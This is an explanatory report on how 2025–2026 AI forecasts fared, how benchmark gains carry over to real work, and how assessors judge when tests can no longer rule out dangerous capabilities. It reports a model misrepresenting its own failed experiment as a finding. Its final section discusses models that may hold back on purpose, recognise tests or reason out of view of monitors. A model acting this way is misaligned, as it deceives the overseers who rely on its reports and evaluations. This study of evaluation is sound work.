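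The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December implies a doubling time of about seven months. But the median expert did not expect the 80% horizon to reach eight hours until 2030, at least three years later, which implies a doubling time of well over two years. Perhaps the experts expected a sharp slowdown, or doubted that METR, whose task suite became unreliable above 16 hours, could ever measure a horizon that long.

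METR's November figures suggest models have already come close to that mark. If the new horizon of about a working week is for 50% success, the 80% horizon would be roughly 7 to 10 hours, based on the usual ratio between the two.

The question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) was whether most panel members would one day agree that it existed. The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047. Answers to such a question can mislead readers because they mix a view about AI with a guess about what other experts will say. The institute revised its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, because it had misreported another question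 with this framing.

### AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with dated predictions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the start of an intelligence explosion had already moved past the scenario's main date to 2028, and the other authors' medians were later still. The post suggested reading the scenario as progress at about the 80th percentile of speed, so actual progress should have been slower if the authors were well calibrated.

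In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that reality had moved about 65% as fast as its scenario. The group estimated a pace for each prediction, then averaged over categories. It preferred this to the median of the individual predictions, which is 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result.

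The scenario's least accurate benchmark prediction was that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the forecasting group's timelines model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the group's original published graph, which contained an error.

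By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of that increase may come from a change in method, because the group had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the failed one for SWE-bench Verified. The scenario put the gap between Chinese and American models at about six months, close to the estimated seven. But it also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort in mid-2026, which had not happened. The group considered its forecast of public attention to AI its biggest error, because a survey measure of that attention had not risen.

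### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 people in the AI 2025 survey, published a forecast on 14 January 2026 for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest, at about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and put the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at 40.

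Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra did not take that number literally, because it was based on so few very long tasks, and relied more on the individual results. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR rated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. AI agents had also built a working web browser and a C compiler, although with very precise instructions. Cotra thought agents would be unlikely to fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and now guessed a time horizon of more than 100 hours for December.

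| Forecast or measurement | 50% horizon | Doublings from 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January forecast, 20th percentile | 15 hours | 1.6 |
| January forecast, median | 24 hours | 2.3 |
| January forecast, 80th percentile | 40 hours | 3.0 |
| March guess for the end of the year | Over 100 hours | Over 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | About 12 hours | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, launched in September | About a working week (40 hours) | 3.0 |

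The last row uses the figure that Faisal reports from METR's November update. It equals the 80th percentile of the January forecast and does not yet include models released since September. If the horizon was 40 hours in September and kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would be nearly 80 hours at the end of December. The January median would then be too low by a factor of about three, and the March guess would be somewhat too high.

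One in five results should fall above the 80th percentile, so one result there does not make Cotra badly calibrated. This result is also uncertain, because ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, and the low end is within Cotra's original range. Growth since January is a more reliable measure, because the same error would probably shift the starting figure too. Horizons grew about eightfold by September, while the median forecast was just under fivefold for the whole year, so by this measure the January forecast was too low.

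Cotra also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful for tasks that long. A person has to do a one-hour debugging job in one go, but a team can usually split a month-long project into parts. If most long projects can be split this way, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

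### Forecasts that were too fast

Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, had thought an eight-hour horizon plausible by August 2025, mainly because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, almost two doublings short. In response, Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

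Greenblatt also predicted that horizons would double about every 170 days over the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's original figure, that rate implies about 12 hours by September 2026, or 18 hours on METR's revised suite, but the reported figure was about 40 hours. Models passed eight hours in February 2026, six months after the date in the fast scenario. Greenblatt therefore seems to have overreacted to one disappointing model, at least for the time horizon. He had considered whether 2025's growth came from a one-time jump with o3, but the later data are evidence against that.

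AI companies have made few predictions precise enough to check. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027 and to match or exceed the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls Anthropic the only AI company with official timelines for AGI, and expresses scepticism about the date. The deadline has not passed. Claude has helped to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics, but the best model still fails most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so Anthropic was probably too optimistic about how broad the abilities would be by then.

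### Do the errors lean one way?

Forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low, but the size of the error depends on who made them. Models gained over seven times as many points on MATH as professional forecasters expected in 2021. For the five tests in the AI 2025 survey, the median ratio of actual to expected gains was 1.1. However, progress was slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

Forecasters may have learned from earlier surprises, or the later groups may have been more enthusiastic about AI from the start. LEAP's results favour the second explanation. Its experts knew the whole record by the spring of 2026, yet within weeks models had nearly reached the level they forecast for the end of the year. However, in the AI 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts than the others but were no more accurate overall.

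Forecasts about the wider world were not consistently too high or too low. Revenue in 2025 was 1.9 times the survey's median forecast, while public concern was less than a third of the median forecast for it. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on such questions partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer. Several of the AI 2025 respondents' errors came from guessing what institutions would do, such as whether companies would publish a score. Understanding AI better would not have helped much with those guesses. Naam argues that forecasts of fast progress also greatly overstate the length of the tasks models complete inside AI companies.

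### Views in November 2026

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts several times, both later and earlier. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the date earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. In the August update, three ways of estimating the date gave similar answers, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence.

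In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic upset forecasters' expectations. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. They attribute 80% of a doubling in speed to AI and assume that the causes multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up was below 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI, will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

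Lifland and colleagues support the new date with several calculations. Simple extrapolations of different trends give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, limited to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives February 2027. Most of these calculations rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data, so they are less independent than they look. METR gives a wide range for the speed-up, and outsiders cannot see most of the evidence. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest reason they changed their view, so a lower estimate of the speed-up would undo much of the revision.

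The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind in the three months to mid-November. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He argues mainly by analogy with mathematics, where models now solve well-defined problems by combining persistence with ideas from many fields. He thinks AI research rewards these abilities even more, because companies care whether a method works and have little need for new theory. Patel quotes Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of enquiry, and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

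Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, takes METR's report as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He sees only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up without a matching increase in computing power rules out the view that computing power already limits progress tightly. Computing power could still become the limit later, when AI supplies far more research labour and companies lack the chips to test its ideas.

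In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the same step, mainly because the evidence does not yet show that better AI can keep improving itself on a fixed supply of computing power. He gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion at more than 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year.

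The shift towards earlier dates is less broad than this list suggests. Davidson and the AI Futures Project were both responding to METR's report. Patel began to change his mind earlier, in response to AI's progress in mathematics, but he cites the report too. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, also helped him research his essay. LEAP's experts gave their median of 2050 in the spring, before the year's largest mathematical results.

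Some of these forecasts may also be impossible to score. The AI Futures Project assumes in its dates that nobody deliberately slows development, so a pause would leave them untested. Erdil's and Kokotajlo's probabilities for 2029 are easier to check. If the explosion has happened by then, Erdil's 20% will have a squared error of 0.64 and Kokotajlo's forecast less than 0.25. If it hasn't, Erdil's error will be 0.04 and Kokotajlo's more than 0.25.

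## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

Models that improve on tests also improve at real work, but they complete much less of it than their test scores suggest. At OpenAI, agents now finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff give them, twice the share in March. Developers who use AI produce far more code, but the amount of finished software has grown much less.

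Most test tasks come with all the necessary information, a clear goal and a program that marks the answer. Suppose a manager asks an engineer why last week's training run was slow. The engineer has to know which records to check and whom to ask, and decide when an explanation is good enough to act on. Someone turning this into a test would supply the records, name the run and plant a single fault, which would remove much of the difficulty.

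Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that test designers also tend to choose a difficulty that separates new models from older ones. A model can go from failing such a test to passing it without producing work close to what an employer would accept.

### Code that passes its tests

METR measured part of the gap between test results and real work in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026). It asked four maintainers from three software projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by AI models. Maintainers are the people who decide what goes into a project. They said whether they would accept each change and, if not, gave the main reason: it did not do its job, it broke other code, or its quality was poor.

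Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

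The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. They also had no chance to revise their work, whereas human contributors usually get comments and try again. METR therefore did not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the models could do. Acceptance rates also rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considered that finding only suggestive.

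An earlier experiment, METR's *Research Update* (2025), had a similar result. Staff spent several hours refining the instructions for an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mainly on how to test its work and submit it properly. They then judged by hand whether a project could use each change without substantial extra work. The agent passed the hidden tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but none of its changes was ready to use.

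### What OpenAI measures inside the company

AI developers can see how agents do on work that nobody designed as a test. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

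An agent can meet the definition while failing many of its tasks and needing help with many others, because the definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on help. In the six months before the announcement, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote.

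In a second report, on 18 November, OpenAI estimated how often agents succeed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, which runs a trained model for users. Serving code can fail in more ways because it has to run fast and work with the rest of a large system, while monitoring mostly requires noticing that something has gone wrong.

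Nobody timed people on these tasks. In the September report, OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. An AI classifier read the records of agents' sessions and judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, but the figures are still estimates.

Leaving out uncertain cases can change the rate. Suppose 100 tasks include 35 clear successes, 41 clear failures and 24 that the classifier cannot decide. The published rate would be 35 out of 76, or 46%. It would be 35% if all the uncertain tasks had failed and 59% if they had all succeeded. SWE-bench's automatic tests accepted work that a careful colleague would reject, and the classifier may do the same.

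### When people change what they delegate

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% does not measure the agents' improvement alone. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and serving code, where they succeed 25%. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of the delegated tasks, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%, even if the agents have not improved at either task.

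Some evidence points to such a shift. OpenAI found that agents' output grew in every category of research work between January and August, notably in monitoring and technical help. As researchers learn what agents do well, they may also stop giving them hopeless tasks.

People who trust agents more may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that during the first half of the year, nearly ten times as large a share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex came to request at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. OpenAI's time bands keep longer tasks from lowering the rate for shorter ones, but they cannot correct for three-hour tasks becoming vaguer or more technically demanding.

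OpenAI could remove this bias by giving October's agents a sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March. Without such a comparison, the direction of the trend is more believable than its size. Agents have improved on many other measures too, so a change in which tasks researchers delegate is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

Researchers' survey answers suggest that they find the agents valuable. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, though the question was hypothetical. In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped to produce key insights for the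 pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Measures of activity are harder to interpret. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. When the figure was 3.1, eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* objected that OpenAI had not shown a matching increase in scientific output. An agent can spend hours on a mistake, and several agents can attempt the same task. OpenAI acknowledges that the pace of research probably will not rise as fast as these measures, because work that agents cannot do becomes the bottleneck.

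Other developers publish less and measure different things. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% cannot be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic's figure measures how much work Claude does, while OpenAI's measures how often an agent succeeds when asked.

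In its model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model and its evaluations, Google has begun to publish data on how AI performs on work inside the company. Naam compares these data with OpenAI's and reports ratios that imply agents reach 80% success on tasks only about 9 minutes long at Google and 12 minutes long at OpenAI.

### Trying to automate Epoch

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff, who know what an acceptable result looks like. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as staff do, and assessors judged the results by the standards they would apply to an employee.

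A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%, but Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In the November trial that Hong reported, the newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, did not meet the employee standard either.

One failure in the October round shows why a high partial score can still leave a person with a lot to do. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set too low a limit on their tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A colleague who read only the write-up could have believed it, and would have had to check how Astra set up the experiment to find the mistake.

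Astra's mistake was one of judgment, and the models generally did worse on tasks that needed it. They did better at coding and data analysis than at planning research or learning a style from examples. Although Fable 5.1 had seen many of Epoch's graphics, it produced a cluttered one, while Epoch's designer made a simple chart.

The average score is also a poor guide to when models will start to pass. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. At 95%, it will meet all ten about 60% of the time. Models would fully automate few tasks as the average rose from 65% towards 90%, and then could automate many within a short period.

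The way Epoch chooses tasks makes a total failure more likely. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always be those they fail. Counting the tasks removed over time would show progress better than counting the models that pass the remaining tasks.

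Scores on the Remote Labor Index, the test built from freelance projects, have risen quickly from a low level. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% of the projects and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%. Better software around the models may account for some of the gain over the earliest scores.

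### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

To support his case against extrapolating from benchmarks, Naam estimated 80% time horizons from internal data at OpenAI and Google and compared them with the horizons that benchmarks would predict for the same models. The benchmark horizon was about 33 times as long as the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. For the scenario in *AI 2027*, the ratios were 111 and 114.

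If Naam is right, forecasters who extend METR's trend to predict when AI will automate research are starting from a figure that is far too high. He also argues that the gap is growing. The size of the gap depends on each of several steps in the comparison.

METR has not measured every model, so Naam estimated the benchmark time horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The conversion assumes that each additional index point multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Gemini 4 Argon scores 166 on the index, according to Epoch AI.

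This step looks reasonable for the comparison with OpenAI. Naam's ratios imply an 80% benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours. METR's latest results put the 50% horizon of the best models at about a working week, which would usually mean an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours. An error in the index score would not change the conclusion much either. The best index score has been rising by about 14 points a year and horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months, so one doubling corresponds to about 4.3 points. A three-point error would therefore change the ratio from 33 to about 20 or 54.

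Naam's largest ratios are much less reliable. He also estimates that the best model from any company had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. At the usual ratio between 80% and 50% horizons, this would mean a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, but METR reports about 40. Much of the difference between the ratios of 33 and 133 therefore seems to come from the conversion and from comparing a company's agents with a different model.

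**From success rates to an internal horizon.** The S-shaped curve that METR uses can turn OpenAI's published success rates into a rough horizon. To do this, the table places each band at its midpoint on a doubling scale, 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours. The last two rows assume that one task in five is impossible for any agent.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
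| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 50% horizon on possible tasks | 1.2 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 80% horizon on possible tasks | 19 minutes | 44 minutes |

The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. But it is far below the two-hour tasks used to calculate it, so it depends on the shape of the curve. The 50% horizon is more reliable because it is close to the length of those tasks. The 50% horizon is about 18 times shorter than METR's working week, so the gap is large at either success level, though choosing 80% makes it look larger.

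The choice between the 80% and 50% horizons matters even more for measuring growth. The 80% horizon hardly changed between March and October, which supports Naam's claim that real-world progress is much slower than the charts predict. The 50% horizon more than doubled, a pace of one doubling every five months. That is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, but faster than the seven-month trend METR reported in 2025.

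A researcher may ask an agent to do something impossible, such as making a wrong idea work or using a system it has no permission to enter. These tasks lower the success rate at every task length. If more than 20% of short tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time).

Impossible tasks could also explain why the 80% horizon barely moved. In the table, setting aside one task in five raises October's 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44. The horizon would then have more than doubled since March, at a rate of about one doubling every six months. OpenAI has not published the share of impossible tasks, and one in five is only an illustration. METR's test should include far fewer impossible tasks, since people have completed most of its tasks.

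Human time may be measured differently in the two data sets. METR times people who are new to the task, and they can take 5 to 18 times as long as people who know the software. OpenAI's tasks come from its own researchers. If the estimated times are for those researchers, they are much shorter than a newcomer would need.

Adjusting for this alone would reduce the ratio of 33 to between 2 and 7. Setting aside one task in five as impossible would reduce it by a further factor of nearly three, which could remove most or all of the gap. But nobody knows whether METR's ratio applies to OpenAI's research, or whose working time OpenAI's classifier estimated. These corrections are so large that 33 is not a reliable measure of how much benchmarks overstate what models can do.

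Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices can bias the internal horizon in either direction. They may hold back tasks an agent would obviously fail, which makes the horizon too long. They may also do quick, easy jobs themselves because explaining them takes longer, which makes it too short. METR's tasks are selected differently, because they must be clear enough for an outsider to attempt and for METR to score. Naam considers this a built-in bias of benchmarks and credits METR with working on it, most recently by adding open-ended tasks.

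Naam's addendum also addresses the objection that Anthropic may simply be far ahead. A lead by Anthropic would not explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI and Google with the benchmark horizons of their own models. Public scores also don't suggest a large lead, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index in October. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls on it to do so.

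Naam is right that managers can't tell from a benchmark horizon which tasks to hand over to an agent. At OpenAI, an agent working alone still fails about two thirds of tasks that would fill most of a working day. His argument that progress is far slower than the charts predict is weaker, because it rests mostly on the 80% horizon. OpenAI could test that argument by having outsiders complete a sample of its researchers' tasks and by publishing how often its own staff fail at them.

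### Output in firms

Measures of firms' output don't depend on estimates of how long a task takes a person. They also account for the time people spend checking and correcting the AI's work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

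The doubling is hard to interpret because developers who are ordered to produce twice as many pull requests can split their work into smaller ones. The steady reversal rate suggests that they did not meet the target by submitting a lot more faulty code. But a firm usually reverses a change only when it causes serious trouble, so awkward code that slows later work can stay in place for years.

Epoch AI studied the public code of OpenAI's Codex and tried to account for the size of each change. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each accepted change without AI. By these estimates, the accepted changes one person contributed in a day would sometimes have taken more than 24 hours of unaided work, and the fraction of such days is small but growing. Acceptance into the project is a stricter test than passing a benchmark. However, the times are AI models'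 estimates, and the best days of a few contributors are weak evidence about the average developer.

More code does not necessarily mean more software for people to use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

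This difference could arise because a release also requires work other than coding, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it with users and fixing what goes wrong. A rise of 180% makes coding 2.8 times as fast. If coding originally took 36% of the time on a release and the other work takes as long as before, the time per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was. A team could then make about 1.3 times as many releases, which matches the 30% increase.

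Other explanations are possible. Each release may contain more than before, in which case the number of releases understates the gain. Some of the extra code may be experiments that nobody intended to publish. The 180% figure is also the largest effect in the study, so comparing it with the rise in releases probably exaggerates how much of the gain is typically lost between writing code and shipping it.

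Reviewing may take up more time as agents produce more. The Rundown AI reports that when OpenAI published a large batch of AI-written mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day after finding a sign error, and revised fourteen others. If agents double the number of results and each takes as long to check as before, a team needs twice as much time for checking. Agents that check their own work well would reduce that time, but the team would still need some way to know when to trust them.

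## How do assessors decide when their tests can no longer rule out a capability?

When a model passes the tests that used to show its limits, assessors have to rely on weaker evidence, such as staff surveys, trends across models and company data that outsiders can only partly check. Developers then either argue that the risk is still low or act as though the model had the capability. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, because of what it expects from future models.

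### How failing a test rules out an ability

Assessors can seldom test a dangerous ability directly. Nobody will hand a model a company's whole research programme for a year to see what happens. Instead, they test something easier and reason as follows:

- A model with the dangerous ability could also do these easier tasks.
- The model fails them.
- The test brought out the best the model can do.
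- Therefore the model lacks the dangerous ability.

Assessors call it rule-out evidence when a model fails a task that any model with the capability should be able to do. For example, a model that could replace a research team should be able to solve one research problem that takes a person eight hours. If a model fails to solve it despite good tools and a generous budget, that model cannot replace the team.

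If the model passes, the test can no longer rule out the capability, but passing does not prove that the model is dangerous. Someone who cannot swim one length of a pool cannot swim the English Channel, but most people who can swim a length could not cross it either.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Before the test, assessors think there is a 10% chance that a new model has the dangerous ability. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the chance after the test.

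| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger if the model fails | Chance if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, and well run | 95% | 5% | 0.6% | 68% |
| Hard, but badly run | 60% | 5% | 4.5% | 57% |
| Outrun | 95% | 90% | 5.3% | 10.5% |

A pass on the outrun test raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 10.5%, because nearly every model passes. On the badly run test, some dangerous models fail because they have poor tools or a tight budget. A dangerous model can also fail by holding back on purpose. In either case, a failure is much less reassuring.

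### Signs that models have outrun a test

The clearest sign that a test can no longer rule out a capability is a score near the test's maximum. Another is a confidence interval with no useful upper end, because ruling out a capability depends more on the upper end than on the central estimate. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran to 60 hours or more, so it could not rule out that the model could do a 40-hour task.

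Assessors should also doubt a test that gives two models the same score when people who use both find one clearly better. The users may be wrong, but the test may have stopped measuring how the models differ.

A fourth sign is that the score depends mainly on the tester's budget. If the score keeps rising as the tester spends more, a failure rules out the capability only at the amount spent. Developers can spend far more than outside testers. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that AI companies use their own models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does.

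Confirming that a test brought out a model's best performance is also getting harder. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that models may have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal that it is holding back. But AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace this check.

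### Asking the staff

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research, because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

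The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding. Five of the 16 did not at first choose the lowest answer, "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR (2026) found that one of the five never answered the question directly, and it objected to Anthropic counting the missing answer as a negative.

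METR's main objection was that "unlikely" covered any chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 30% would have produced the same unanimous result as 16 who thought it was 1%. The wording could also have lowered the answers, because the question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic questioned only the employees whose answers implied higher risk, although METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard. METR also doubted that the employees' answers were well calibrated, because its own randomised trials had shown that people struggle to judge AI's effect on their work.

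METR also objected to Anthropic's assumption that a model would have to automate research fully before it became dangerous in this way. METR argued that progress could speed up enormously if AI carried out all the engineering, experiments and analysis, even if people still chose the direction. If so, a model's inability to replace a researcher would not rule out the danger, even if the survey measured that inability accurately.

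METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of it doing so. Evidence from public use comes too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model. METR began the review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review did not cover.

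METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. It also suggested tracking leading indicators, such as the efficiency of training methods and spending on research, which can show a change before models' test scores do.

### Trials and outside reviews

A controlled trial measures what people can do with a model's help. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, then compare the two groups' success. Such a trial comes closer to the real concern than a test of the model alone, but it needs many participants to rule out a harmful effect.

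Suppose a trial gives 30 people access to the model and 30 people no access, and six in each group succeed. The best estimate is that the model makes no difference, but the 95% interval extends about 20 percentage points either way. The trial therefore cannot rule out that the model doubles the success rate from 20% to 40%. Narrowing that margin to five points would take about 490 people in each group. Recruiting and testing that many people could take months, and a newer model may be released before the results are ready.

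An outside review can be faster because the reviewers use evidence the developer already has. For its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on a questionnaire, an interview with one Anthropic employee and the company's scores on 212 benchmarks. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

Such a review depends on the developer's cooperation. Anthropic could edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 assessment before METR approved the final text. It could also have vetoed METR's review of the February report, but it didn't do so or remove anything. METR had much more access for its autumn study of Anthropic's research, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR still could not freely use the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

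### Acting before the evidence is complete

A developer can leave a margin for late evidence by asking what its models will soon be able to do, as Anthropic's survey did with its three-month limit. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. A margin based on this trend can still be too small for a model that jumps ahead of it. Epoch AI estimated, for example, that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws.

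A developer can also take precautions without deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic said it was acting as though its models could significantly help people make or use chemical or biological weapons, according to a report carried by the trading platform Webull. It also raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company said its existing arguments would probably still have supported the lower rating, but it chose the higher one because it was uncertain.

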